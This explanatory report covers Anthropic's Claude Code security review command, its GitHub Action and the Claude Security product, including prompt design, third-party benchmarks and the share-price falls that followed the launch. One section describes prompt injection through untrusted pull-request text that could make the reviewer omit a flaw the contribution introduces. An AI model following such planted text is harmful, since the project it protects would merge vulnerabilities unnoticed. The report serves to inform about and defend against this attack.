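# Claude Code's security review tools and Claude Code Security, 2025–2026

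## The /security-review command and GitHub Action of August 2025

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should prevent. SQL injection is a standard example. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written customer search pastes whatever name the user typed into its query. Someone who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer's record.

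Programmers have long looked for such flaws with static analysis, which checks source code without running it. The usual tool compares the code with fixed rules, each describing a known bad pattern. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, says these rules catch exposed passwords and outdated encryption but often miss broken access control and flaws in business logic. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives much the same account. If an invoice page shows any customer any invoice, or a shop accepts the same voucher twice, the flaw is a missing check. Every line of the code may look ordinary, so a rule has no bad pattern to match.

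Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It lets Claude read and search a project's files and, with the user's permission, edit them and run commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, it can also hand parts of a job to sub-agents. Programmers often use the website GitHub to submit a proposed change for review, called a pull request, before anyone merges it into the main version of the code. The lines that a proposed change adds or removes are called a diff.

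### The two tools and the flaws they caught

Anthropic released two security reviewers for Claude Code on August 6, 2025, and described them in *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* (2025). The first is the /security-review command, which a developer types into Claude Code, typically just before committing a change. The developer can then ask Claude to fix the vulnerabilities it found. The second is a GitHub Action, a script that GitHub runs automatically, in this case when somebody opens a pull request. It reviews the changed code, filters out likely false positives (reported vulnerabilities that are not real), and comments on the affected lines with a recommended fix.

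Logan Graham, who led the work at Anthropic, told VentureBeat that the amount of code in the world might grow ten-, a hundred- or a thousandfold within a couple of years, and that only models could keep up with securing it. He called the product itself "just one additional tool." Anthropic's help page, *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code*, likewise advises users to keep their manual code reviews.

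As evidence, Anthropic cited two flaws that the Action had caught in the company's own code. One was in an internal tool that started a local web server meant to accept connections only from the user's machine. The Action found that an outsider could use DNS rebinding to reach the server and run arbitrary code on that machine (remote code execution).

DNS translates a site's name into a numerical address. Suppose the user opens a page at evil.example, which the attacker controls. The browser lets a script on that page send requests to evil.example and read the replies, but stops it from reading replies from other sites. The attacker then changes the DNS record so that evil.example points to 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself. Because the name is the same, the browser still allows the requests, which now go to the private server. They look local to the server because they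 come from the user's own computer. Anthropic's team fixed the flaw before merging the change.

The other flaw was in a proxy that an engineer had built to manage internal credentials. A proxy forwards requests on behalf of other programs, and this one was vulnerable to server-side request forgery (SSRF). In SSRF, an attacker influences where a server sends its requests and can direct them to machines that outsiders cannot reach, such as an internal database. This is particularly dangerous in a proxy that handles credentials, because a forged request might carry a valid key.

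The rebinding flaw is a fair example of what pattern matching has trouble detecting, because opening a local server is normal and the fault is that the program never checks which site name a request was addressed to. But Anthropic chose these two successes, and did not publish alongside them how many flaws the Action had missed or how many false alarms its engineers had to read. The cases show that the tool can find serious flaws, but not how often it does.

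### Inside the prompt

The /security-review command is essentially a 191-line text file, nearly all of it in plain English. Anthropic published it on GitHub as *security-review.md*, so anyone can read how the review is supposed to work.

When a developer types `/security-review`, Claude Code first runs four commands in git, the program that keeps a project's history, and pastes the results into the prompt. These results show the state of the working folder, the names of the changed files, the list of commits and the full diff. A header lists the tools the review may use, none of which edits files: read-only git commands, file reading and searching, and the tool that starts sub-tasks.

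Claude then studies the repository, the project's full collection of files. Anthropic instructs it to identify which security libraries the project already uses, how the existing code cleans user input, and the project's threat model, meaning who might attack it, what they can reach, and what must be protected. Claude then compares the new code with the old. For example, if forty existing database queries pass user input in a separate, safe field and the new query inserts it directly into the query text, the difference suggests a possible vulnerability. Finally, Claude traces data from where users enter it to sensitive operations where it could do harm. Anthropic tells it to look for problems involving injection, authentication and authorization, cryptography and secrets, the execution of an attacker's code, and exposed data.

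All of this happens in a sub-task, a separate run of the model with its own instructions, which returns a list of candidate vulnerabilities. Claude then starts another sub-task for each candidate, all in parallel, to decide whether it is a false positive and give a confidence score from 1 to 10. Claude drops every candidate that scores below 8. For the rest, it writes a report with the file and line, the severity, how an attacker could exploit the flaw, and a recommended fix.

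A separate sub-task judges each candidate, not the one that found it. The engineer Oleksii Nikiforov, who analyzed the prompt on nikiforovall.blog in July 2026, argues that an agent reviewing its own output tends to keep what it wrote, and that telling it to be critical doesn't fix this within the same conversation. A fresh sub-task has not seen the reasoning that produced the claim. Anthropic gives the same reason in its documentation for a related plugin that reviews Claude's edits as it works, where the reviewer is a separate call that starts from the diff.

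The argument is plausible, but neither Nikiforov nor Anthropic supports it there with a measurement. It is also weaker if both sub-tasks run on the same model, because the judge may well repeat the finder's mistake about how a library works.

Anthropic also restricts the judging sub-task to reading code and forbids it to run commands or reproduce the attack. Nikiforov thinks this is sensible, because a judge that could execute code would use up its working memory trying to do so and run out of time. The score is therefore an estimate from reading the code, without anyone having tried the attack.

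Nikiforov also likes the fixed cut-off, because "drop anything below 8" is arithmetic, while "keep the good ones" would require a second judgement. In the command, however, Claude applies the cut-off by following another English instruction. The Action is built somewhat differently. Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, the guide that accompanies the Action, lists one Python file for the filtering logic and another for the prompts, but describes the command as providing the same analysis.

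### Why half the prompt is about what to leave out

Nikiforov counts 10,708 characters in the prompt, about 47% of which are instructions for filtering false positives. Including exclusions elsewhere in the prompt, just over half the text covers what Claude should not report, and only about a fifth describes vulnerabilities. Nikiforov's explanation is that the model can already recognize SQL injection but needs longer instructions to judge which findings a working engineer would want to read about.

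In the prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that it is "better to miss some theoretical issues than flood the report with false positives" and sets a threshold of more than 80% confidence that an attacker could really exploit the flaw. False positives are a particular problem for a tool that comments on every pull request, because if nine comments in ten are noise, developers will stop reading them and miss the useful one.

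The list of hard exclusions has 18 entries. Some examples:

- Denial of service, in which an attacker overloads or crashes a program so that others cannot use it. Claude is to leave this out even where the attack would work.
- Vulnerabilities in outdated third-party libraries, on the ground that teams manage these separately.
- Memory errors in Rust, a language designed to prevent them.
- SSRF where the attacker controls only the path of the request and cannot choose the machine it goes to. The proxy flaw at Anthropic would survive this rule only if the attacker could redirect the request to another host or change its protocol.

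Nikiforov thinks each exclusion was added after somebody ran an earlier version on real code and got a silly finding. Two different entries are numbered 16, which is consistent with this explanation but shows only that somebody added to the list without tidying it, not why they did so.

Twelve precedents follow the exclusions. One is that environment variables, the settings an operating system passes to a program when it starts, are trusted. Anthropic reasons that attackers generally cannot change them in a secure environment, so an attack that depends on changing one does not count. Another is that UUIDs, which are long random identifiers, are impossible to guess. A third covers React and Angular, two popular toolkits for building web pages. Both generally prevent cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, so Claude should report it only where the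 code uses one of the toolkits' unsafe methods.

Nikiforov prefers precedents to exclusions because a reason can apply to cases that nobody listed. But people can also apply a reason where it is false. For example, if outsiders' input ends up in an environment variable on a shared build server, the ruling would exclude a working attack.

A hypothetical example shows what the score threshold adds to these rules. A pull request adds a page where an online shop's customers can search for and download their invoices. The finding sub-task proposes three candidates, and three judging sub-tasks score them.

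| Candidate | Score | Anthropic's label for that score | Result |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The search pastes the customer's text into a database query | 9 | High confidence, likely true | Reported |
| The download page never checks who owns the invoice | 7 | High confidence, likely true | Dropped |
| The page writes the web addresses it serves to a log | 3 | Low confidence, likely noise | Dropped |

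The logging candidate was rightly rejected, since logging web addresses is safe under one of the precedents. The invoice candidate is a harder case. Perhaps the judge gave it a 7 because the ownership check might be in a shared part of the program that it did not find. If there is no such check and the flaw is real, Claude found two real vulnerabilities but reported only one. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is then 100%, and its recall, the share of the real vulnerabilities that it reports, is 50%. With a threshold of 7, both would have been 100%.

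If the check had existed after all, a threshold of 7 would have produced one false alarm in two reports, which is the outcome Anthropic set the threshold to avoid. The labelling seems harder to defend, because a 7 on Anthropic's own scale is a likely true vulnerability, yet the next instruction is to discard it. The developer never learns of it, because Claude's final reply must contain only the report.

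The loss may also be greater for some kinds of flaw than others. An injection flaw often shows in the changed lines themselves, but a missing access check can depend on code anywhere in the project, so a careful reviewer has more reason to doubt it. Rule-based tools already miss broken access control. This is an inference from how the prompt works, and only tests can settle it. Teams can change the trade-off, since Anthropic invites users to copy the file into their own project and edit it, and the Action accepts custom filtering instructions.

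### Where the announcement and the prompt differ

A team that relied on the announcement alone would expect two things that the prompt does not deliver.

The first concerns dependencies, the third-party packages that a program is built on. Anthropic listed "dependency vulnerabilities" among the patterns the command checks for, which the help page describes as known issues in third-party packages. The guide to the Action adds typosquatting, which means publishing a malicious package under a name that resembles a popular one. Yet the prompt instructs Claude to leave out vulnerabilities related to outdated third-party libraries, and none of its categories covers packages. A developer whose project depends on an outdated library with a published vulnerability should expect /security-review not to report it, and needs a separate dependency scanner to find it.

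The announcement is also misleading about scope. According to it, Claude will "search your codebase for potential vulnerabilities", and Graham told VentureBeat about an agent that would review "the code that you're writing or your repository". The prompt limits the review to security problems that the pending changes introduce, and rules out comments on existing ones. Anthropic's *Commands*, the current reference for Claude Code, describes the command more narrowly, as reviewing the diff between the developer's branch and the default branch on the server.

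Claude searches the wider codebase during a review, as Anthropic told VentureBeat at the time, but only to understand the change. The command has nothing to review in a project with no pending changes, even if the existing code has many vulnerabilities. For existing code, Anthropic's documentation now directs users to ask Claude to review particular files, or to use the plugin version of Claude Security, the product Anthropic previewed in February 2026 as Claude Code Security. Claude Security has since gained its own pull-request integration, according to *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (Smith, 2026), so GitHub users can now choose between two Anthropic reviewers with similar names.

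### Pull requests from strangers

A tool that reviews every pull request reads text written by whoever opened it, and on a public project that can be anyone. Microsoft (2026) described the general pattern in an article about a different Claude action for GitHub. A pull request's title, description, comments and diff can all end up in the model's prompt, some of that text comes from untrusted people, and the workflow acts on the model's output. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model wrongly follows instructions contained in the material it reads. A contributor could, for instance, include text meant to stop the tool from reporting a flaw that the contribution introduces.

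Prompt injection could do more than cause a missed finding, because Anthropic's recommended setup gives the Action an API key, which lets its holder use Claude at the project's expense, and permission to write on pull requests. In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University confirmed that prompt injection works against the Action, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

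One of the command's hard exclusions covers user-controlled content placed in an AI's system prompt, the standing instructions a model works under. The command does not treat this as a vulnerability, so it would be little help to a team building a similar AI tool.

Anthropic warns in its guide that the Action "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It recommends a GitHub setting that requires a project maintainer to review every outside contributor's pull request and approve the run before the workflow starts.

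## What tests of Claude Code as a security reviewer have found

Anthropic published no error rates with its two reviewers, so the measurements come from outsiders, most of whom sell competing tools. Semgrep, which makes a static analyzer, published an early test, *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), four weeks after the release of the /security-review command. It ran Claude Code with the Sonnet 4 model on 11 open-source Python web applications and checked every report by hand. Claude Code found 46 real vulnerabilities, but only 14% of its reports were correct.

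Semgrep wrote its own short prompt for the test and ran it separately for each of six kinds of vulnerability. In the prompt, Semgrep told Claude that somebody had reported several flaws of that kind in the code and asked it to find them all. This wording assumes that the flaws exist, which may have encouraged false alarms. In a side trial, Semgrep ran /security-review on the whole codebases of three of the applications, and it found one flaw. The trial is weak evidence of how the command performs when reviewing a change, since it covered only whole codebases.

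Claude Code did best on one of the flaws that rule-based tools tend to miss. Its reports that a page failed to check who owned a record, as in the invoice example above, were right in 13 of 59 cases, compared with 2 of 38 for SQL injection. Semgrep attributes this to the model's trouble following data through several files and functions. The test used Sonnet 4, which is now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

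### The same code, reviewed twice

Semgrep also repeated one search on three applications. On one of them, identical runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. Semgrep suspects that Claude loses details when it summarizes a large codebase to fit its working memory. The variation is a problem because many tracking systems treat a vulnerability as fixed if the latest scan doesn't report it.

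Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, measured more systematically how consistently Claude Code repeats its findings. They work for Snyk, another maker of static analysis tools, and used its analyzer's findings in ten small JavaScript applications as the reference list. They ran Claude Code five times on each application with each of five model settings, using their own audit prompt. Of the 158 vulnerabilities Claude found that were on the list, 134 recurred in all five runs. Of its 161 other findings, 22 recurred in all five runs and 80 appeared only once.

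Results depended heavily on the model. Opus 4.6 at medium effort (a setting for how much the model reasons) produced five extra findings, all of which recurred at least once. Sonnet 4.6 at the same setting produced 60, of which 37 appeared in only one run.

Repeating a review and keeping only the findings that recur would remove a lot of noise, but a recurring finding can still be wrong. In one application, all 25 runs reported SQL injection in a function that writes the query to a log and never sends it to a database. In another, all 25 runs reported a probably real SQL injection that Snyk's analyzer had missed.

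### Snyk's test of /security-review

The most informative test so far is VulnBench 2.0, from October 2026, because it ran the command itself. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, assembled 108 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source web applications and confirmed each with a working attack. In 62 of them, the attacker's data passes through more than one file. Each tool received the source code and no hints about its vulnerabilities.

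The scoring is strict. A report has to name the right kind of flaw and locate it to within two lines. For 90 of the 108 vulnerabilities, it has to locate both the source, where the attacker's input enters, and the sink, where that input does harm. In the customer search described earlier, the source is the line that reads the typed name and the sink is the line that runs the query. The other 18 vulnerabilities are simpler, and one correct location is enough.

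This rule greatly affects some tools' scores. OpenAI's Codex Security, running the GPT-5.6 Sol model, scored 34 but pointed to the right file for 80, often naming the top of a function instead of the dangerous line inside it. The rule has much less effect on Claude Code, which gains at most three matches with a ten-line tolerance.

| Tool and setting | Found, of 108 | Precision | Time for 20 applications | Model cost |
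| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Snyk Code, a static analyzer | 89 | 21% | 8 minutes | None |
| /security-review, Opus 5, very high effort | 85 | 75% | About 5.6 hours | About $165 |
| /security-review, Opus 5, medium effort | 81 | 77% | 2.8 hours | $80 |

The difference between 89 and 85 could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 vulnerabilities that only one of the tools found, Snyk Code found 16 and Opus 5 found 12. If the tools were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time.

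Together, Snyk Code and Opus 5 found 101 flaws, and none of the five other comparable configurations found any that both had missed. Snyk Code caught all 11 open redirects, in which a site forwards visitors to an address the attacker chose, while Opus 5 caught five. Opus 5 caught all three flaws that let users read or change data they should not control, and Snyk Code caught none. There was reason to suspect that the command's confidence threshold would discard such flaws more often than others. These three cases don't support that suspicion, but they are too few to rule it out.

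Snyk Code's precision looks much worse than the command's, but the comparison is partly unfair because most of Snyk Code's unmatched reports concerned kinds of flaw that the benchmark does not score. Nobody showed that these reports, which included 195 of hard-coded credentials, were false. Counting only the scored kinds, precision was 69% for Snyk Code and 81% for /security-review with Opus 5 at very high effort. Both figures are minimums because the reference list is incomplete. The AI tools reported at least seven real vulnerabilities missing from it, and Claude Code reported six of those.

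At very high effort, the command took about 17 minutes and cost about $8 per application. At medium effort, it cost half as much and found four fewer vulnerabilities. Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, found 73 vulnerabilities for roughly $39 in total. A team that ran both Snyk Code and Opus 5 at very high effort would have to read 539 reports to get 101 matches.

### Swapping the prompt

In its prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to leave out certain flaws, and Tal and colleagues tested what Claude misses as a result. They picked three classes of flaw from the prompt's text before looking at any results by class. The prompt excludes regular-expression denial of service, in which crafted input makes a text-matching pattern run for an extremely long time. Claude may report the other two, open redirects and prototype pollution, only with extremely high confidence. In prototype pollution, an attacker alters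 a JavaScript object from which other objects inherit properties.

Twenty of the 108 vulnerabilities belong to these classes. Snyk Code found 18 of them, and /security-review with Opus 5 found 9. The researchers then replaced the command with a general audit prompt and ran Opus 5 again at the same effort, and it found 16. They had decided beforehand that a gain of at least five, with little change in the other classes, would count as evidence that the command's prompt caused the misses. In the other classes, the count rose only from 69 to 71 of 78.

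The swap replaced the whole prompt, not just its exclusions, so it can't show which instruction caused the difference. But the exclusions are the most likely cause, because seven of the ten extra vulnerabilities were in the three restricted classes. The score for open redirects rose from five to nine out of 11. The evidence is weaker for prototype pollution, because Opus 5 had reported all six cases even with the command but lost credit for two.

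So a harness (the prompts, tools and program steps around a model) can keep flaws the model is able to find out of the results. The choice of model matters about as much. Replacing the prompt raised the total from 83 to 93 of 105, with one application left out of the comparison, while replacing Sonnet 5 with Opus 5 under the same command raised it from 73 to 85 of 108. A benchmark score for Opus 5 is therefore a poor guide to a product built on it unless one also knows what the product's instructions exclude.

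More surprisingly, the exclusions seem to have barely improved precision, which was 75% with the command and 73% without it. The run without the command also cost about a third less. The exclusions may help more in daily use. Every application in VulnBench contains at least two exploitable vulnerabilities, whereas many pull requests contain none, so anything reported in them would be a false alarm. Anthropic wrote the exclusions for such pull requests, which VulnBench does not test.

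There are other reasons for caution:

- All the researchers work for Snyk, and the person in charge of Snyk Code is one of them. They did publish the applications, the answers and every run, so others can rescore the results.
- They planted many of the vulnerabilities with the help of AI models, including Anthropic's, which could make them easier for Claude to recognize. Some of the planting prompts drew on a Snyk vulnerability database, which could favor Snyk Code.
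- Each AI configuration ran once per application. Given how much Claude's findings can vary, small differences between settings may not recur.
- The command was not doing its normal job. Snyk gave it whole applications instead of a diff, along with standing instructions to find every reachable vulnerability.

### Reviewing real changes

SecPRBench, a benchmark from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, comes closer to the job of reviewing a pull request. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* They started from published security fixes in nine large C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, and traced each flaw back to the change that had introduced it. This gave them 265 changes that developers had merged without noticing the flaw. For most of these, they confirmed the link by running the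 same attack on the code before the change, after it, and after the fix.

Each model saw the diff, the developer's message and the rest of the code, but not the project's history. It earned credit only for explaining the root cause. Claude Opus 5.5 judged all the explanations, including its own, which could have biased the verdicts. Using Sonnet 4.6 as the judge instead changed only seven of the 265 verdicts on Opus 5.5, some in its favor and some against it.

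The eight models tested found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5 found 74.0%, statistically tied with the three models that scored higher, and Sonnet 5 found 59.2%. An Opus 5.5 review took 1.4 minutes and cost $0.44 on average, which is cheap enough to run on every pull request.

In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong mechanism. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, let a request keep pointing to memory that curl had already released. All eight models reported a problem in that file, but four called it a memory leak and three called it a logic error. A developer who acted on either description could easily leave the dangerous pointer in place.

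Recall also fell when understanding a flaw required more files. Across all eight models, it was about 70% for flaws that required one file and 39% for those that required five or more. Opus 5.5 found 86% of memory-safety flaws but 62% of logic errors. A diff shows the reviewer where to look, and the remaining difficulty is working out how the changed lines interact with unchanged code.

Yang and colleagues ran the Claude models in Claude Code with their own prompt, not with /security-review. They instructed the models to report every plausible failure, even without a complete exploit. Anthropic's instructions for /security-review are nearly the opposite, so the command might well have found fewer of these flaws and raised fewer false alarms. The benchmark could not have shown a drop in false alarms, because it does not measure precision. Opus 5.5 still reported something on 85% of the repaired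 versions, though some of those reports may describe other real flaws.

The researchers tested two security harnesses. Anthropic's Defending Code reference harness raised Opus 5.5's recall from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it completed, partly because it reported 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5. Its median cost was about ten times as high. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it reported nothing on many changes.

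Misleading text in a change can also sway AI reviewers, according to earlier research that Yang and colleagues cite.

### Claude Security

No independent test of Claude Security, Anthropic's managed product, appears to have been published. The available figures are poor, and they come from Semgrep, which sells a competing product.

In Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (June 2026), Claude Security running Opus 4.8 had a precision of 63.6% and a recall of 12.2%. The same model with a carefully tuned prompt did about as well but cost $0.77 per real vulnerability found, compared with $72.55 for Claude Security. Semgrep's own product, also running Opus 4.8, had a recall of 43.5%.

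A second test, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), covered only missing ownership checks. Semgrep could use Anthropic's Mythos model only inside Claude Security. That combination found 20 of the 144 missing checks (14%) at 80% precision, while Opus 5 with an ordinary prompt found 38%. The comparison is rough because Claude Security was looking for many kinds of vulnerability, and Semgrep used a different method to match Claude Security's reports to the known flaws.

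Recall was 79% in Snyk's test of Claude Code and 12% in Semgrep's test of Claude Security. Newer models probably explain part of the gap. In Semgrep's August test, Opus 4.8 found 14% of the ownership flaws and Opus 5 found 38%. The amount of code may explain more. Snyk's applications have at most about 60,000 lines, and *Benchmarking Endor Labs AI SAST* (Johnson and Durieux, 2026) reports that Claude examined less than 10% of the security-relevant code in a large Java codebase.

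Endor Labs, which sells its own scanner, ran a test on eight projects containing 192 real vulnerabilities, and its product came first. Claude Opus 4.7 found about 74, and the free version of Semgrep's analyzer found about 80. The analyzer also raised more than 460 false alarms, while 72% of Claude's reports were correct.

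## Claude Code Security: how the product works and why cybersecurity shares fell

The /security-review command normally examines one proposed change rather than all the code a company already runs. On February 20, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Code Security, which scans a whole codebase. It was a limited research preview for customers on the Enterprise and Team plans, Anthropic's subscriptions for organizations. Maintainers of open-source projects could apply for free, faster access. In the announcement, *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), Anthropic said its team had found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software with the Opus 4.6 model.

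### From a scan to an approved patch

Users connected the tool to a GitHub repository and asked for a scan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026). Claude worked out how the program's components interact and traced data between them. It then tried to prove or disprove each result and filtered out those it considered false positives.

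Each remaining finding had a severity rating, to help the team decide which flaws to fix first, and a confidence rating, to show how sure Claude was that the flaw was real. Anthropic included the confidence rating because source code alone often isn't enough to tell whether a flaw is real. For example, the invoice page that never checks who owns an invoice has a high-severity flaw, since any customer could read everyone else's invoices. But a gateway in front of the program may check ownership, and the gateway's settings may not be in the repository. Claude should then report the flaw with a lower confidence rating and let somebody who knows the gateway decide.

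The findings appeared in a dashboard, each with a plain-language explanation and a button that made Claude write a patch. A person had to approve any change to the code.

CSIS points out that such a tool cannot easily determine whether attackers could exploit a flaw in a live system, because that also depends on configuration, infrastructure and how people use the program. Anthropic's later changes to the product partly address this.

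### Later versions

On April 30, Anthropic renamed the product Claude Security, moved it to the newer Opus 4.7 model and opened it to all Enterprise customers as a public beta. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), hundreds of organizations had tried the preview and wanted continuing coverage instead of one-off audits, so Anthropic added scheduled scans. Users could also limit a scan to one directory and record why they had dismissed a finding, so the next reviewer wouldn't have to investigate it again. Team customers had qualified for the preview, but Anthropic said only that they would get the beta "soon", and in late October it was still limited to Enterprise customers.

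A plugin released in July runs a similar scan inside Claude Code, on the user's own machine. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Security Plugin* (2026) dates the release to July 22. The plugin did not require an Enterprise plan, and it could scan code that the hosted service could not reach at the time, such as repositories on networks that block incoming connections.

The biggest update followed on October 21. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* that Claude now scans everything once and then keeps scanning the changes, with a thoroughness that depends on their risk and complexity. One project can include several repositories, so Claude can find flaws that arise between two services.

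Claude Security also checks open findings against each change, marks a finding as fixed when a patch arrives, and reopens it if the flaw returns. This should avoid the problem Semgrep pointed out, that a flaw can look fixed just because the latest scan missed it. But the method relies on Claude to judge correctly whether a patch works.

The third addition is a threat model that Claude drafts from the code. The team can edit it and add facts that the code doesn't show, such as how the company deploys the program, and later scans use it to decide which flaws to report and how severe they are. In the invoice example, the team could write that the gateway checks ownership, and Claude would have a good reason to stop reporting the flaw. But if somebody later removed that check without updating the threat model, Claude might still leave out the flaw after it had become real. Anthropic warns users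 of the plugin, which has a similar feature, that a wrong statement can hide a vulnerability.

The hosted scans now use Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models for cybersecurity, which users can otherwise access only through a verification program. According to Cornelißen's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026), customers pay for the computing they use, with no platform fee. The service does not support zero data retention, under which Anthropic would keep none of the customer's data. Cornelißen considers this serious for a tool that reads a company's entire source code and builds a threat model from it.

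Anthropic says thousands of organizations have found over a million vulnerabilities with the product since April. Cornelißen notes that no independent party has checked that number. It also doesn't show how many of the findings were real or how many have been fixed.

### How the plugin checks its findings

Anthropic describes the plugin as the capabilities behind Claude Security, packaged for Claude Code. Its code is public, so reading it is the best way to see how verification works, although the hosted service may differ in detail. Nikiforov analyzed the July version on nikiforovall.blog.

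In that version, one agent divided up the codebase and others searched the parts for vulnerabilities. Three more agents then judged each candidate without seeing one another's votes. One focused on whether an attacker could reach the flaw, another on whether an attack would do real damage, and the third on whether an existing defense blocked it. Anthropic told all three to assume the finding was false unless they could confirm a complete attack path and cite a file and line for each part of it. An ordinary program counted the votes and kept the finding if at least two judges accepted it. If a judge failed to return a vote, the program dropped the finding and recorded that it had done so.

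As a hypothetical example of how a panel can help, suppose each of three judges wrongly accepts 20% of false findings and correctly accepts 90% of real ones, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two accept a false finding is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. The same calculation for a real finding, using the 90% rate, gives about 97%.

| Rule | False findings that pass | Real findings that pass |
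| :- | :- | :- |
| One judge decides | 20% | 90% |
| Two of three must accept | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| All three must accept | 0.8% | 72.9% |

With 100 real and 100 false findings, replacing one judge with a panel of three and requiring two votes would raise precision from 82% to about 90% and also increase recall. Requiring all three votes would remove nearly every false finding but also discard more than a quarter of the real ones.

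Three judges that run on the same model are unlikely to do this well, because they may repeat one another's mistakes, just as a single judge may repeat the finder's. Suppose shared mistakes account for half of each judge's wrong acceptances. Then, of 100 false findings, all three judges accept the same 10, and each independently accepts 10 of the other 90. The panel passes the first 10 and about 3 of the rest, so 13% get through instead of 10%. If the judges always made the same mistakes, the panel would be no better than one judge, at 20% and 90%.

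Claude makes some mistakes consistently. For example, it falsely reported the same SQL injection flaw in all 25 of Snyk's runs on one application. Those runs tested Claude's ability to find flaws, not to judge them, but a panel would have trouble correcting a mistake that Claude repeats so consistently.

Giving the judges different questions should make their mistakes less alike, and Nikiforov prefers it to using three identical skeptics. But it doesn't suit a majority vote well. A vulnerability is real only if an attacker can reach it, it does harm, and nothing blocks it. If only the judge looking for defenses notices that something blocks the attack, the other two can outvote that judge. The highest effort setting in the July version offered some protection against this. A finding that passed by two votes to one went to a fresh panel of three, and another agent then reviewed every remaining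 finding, with instructions from Anthropic to look for the strongest reason to reject it.

Anthropic has since changed how it describes the checks. In both the July and current versions of its documentation page, *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities*, it says that independent agents review every finding. The current version adds that findings receive the same verification at low, medium and high effort, and that high effort means more searching. Anthropic no longer mentions extra checks at the top setting and doesn't state how many judges there are or how many must agree, so the two-of-three rule may no longer apply.

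The plugin can now also check findings from other scanners. Anthropic warns that the plugin is more likely to reject a real finding if the other scanner described it briefly, and advises users to read the rejected findings themselves. For each patch the plugin suggests, an agent that did not write it runs the project's tests where possible and checks that the patch fixes the flaw, adds no new vulnerability and does not otherwise change the program's behavior. If the agent cannot confirm all of this, the user gets a note instead of a patch.

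### The share-price falls of February 20 and 23

Anthropic announced the original preview at 1 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, three hours before US stock markets closed. Cybersecurity shares began falling within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). By the close, CrowdStrike was down almost 8% and Cloudflare just over 8%, SiliconANGLE reported. JFrog lost about a quarter of its value.

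*Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, by the research firm Forrester, lists the falls in share prices. It measures them from Friday's opening price to that day's close, so its figures differ slightly from the usual ones, which start from the previous day's close.

| Company | Main business | Fall on Friday, from open to close |
| :- | :- | :- |
| JFrog | Storing and distributing finished software packages | 24.6% |
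| GitLab | Hosting source code, with security scanners built in | 8.7% |
| Okta | Logins and user identity | 8.3% |
| CrowdStrike | Detecting attacks on running computers | 7.3% |
| Cloudflare | Delivering and protecting websites | 7.1% |
| Zscaler | Secure connections to company networks | 4.3% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Firewalls and network security | 1.1% |

Shares kept falling on Monday, February 23. Reuters reported that CrowdStrike, Zscaler and the monitoring company Datadog were down around 11%, Okta and Fortinet roughly 6%, SentinelOne 5% and Palo Alto Networks 3% (Singh, 2026, *CrowdStrike, Datadog and other cybersecurity stocks slide after Anthropic's AI tool launch*). These were probably intraday figures, because CrowdStrike closed down 9.85% (Briefing.com, 2026, *Stock Market Update*). It lost about 17% over the two days.

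### Did the product cause the falls?

The timing is strong evidence that the announcement set off Friday's selling. The main US indexes finished the week higher, so a general market fall does not explain it well.

Investors also had a plausible business reason to sell some of these shares. Forrester argued that companies paying six-figure sums for rule-based scanners would reconsider if similar or better analysis came with a subscription they already had. Anthropic would only need a good enough scanner to take those customers. The later pricing weakens this argument somewhat, because customers pay for each scan's computing on top of their subscriptions, and the scans in Semgrep's June test were expensive.

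However, competition from a code scanner doesn't explain the pattern of losses well. Okta fell almost as much as GitLab, although Okta manages logins and GitLab sells code scanning. CSIS names Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck among the companies whose core business the product could damage. All four were private, so investors who feared for code scanners had to sell other stocks.

Even JFrog's fall may not reflect a real threat. Forrester saw it as the clearest sign of one, but Morgan Stanley's Sanjit Singh called the selling excessive. According to Oninvest's summary of Singh's note, JFrog protects binaries, the finished programs that computers run, as well as source code.

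Other analysts were equally skeptical. Barclays said the selling "seems incongruent" and did not regard the tool as a competitor to any of the companies it covered, according to Suresh's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026). Brian Essex of J.P. Morgan called the reaction "relatively indiscriminate", Circlo reported. Essex's opinion warrants some caution because he was already recommending five of the affected shares and kept doing so. The same caution applies to CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, although he was correct when he told customers and investors that Claude finds bugs in source code while CrowdStrike responds to attacks on running systems.

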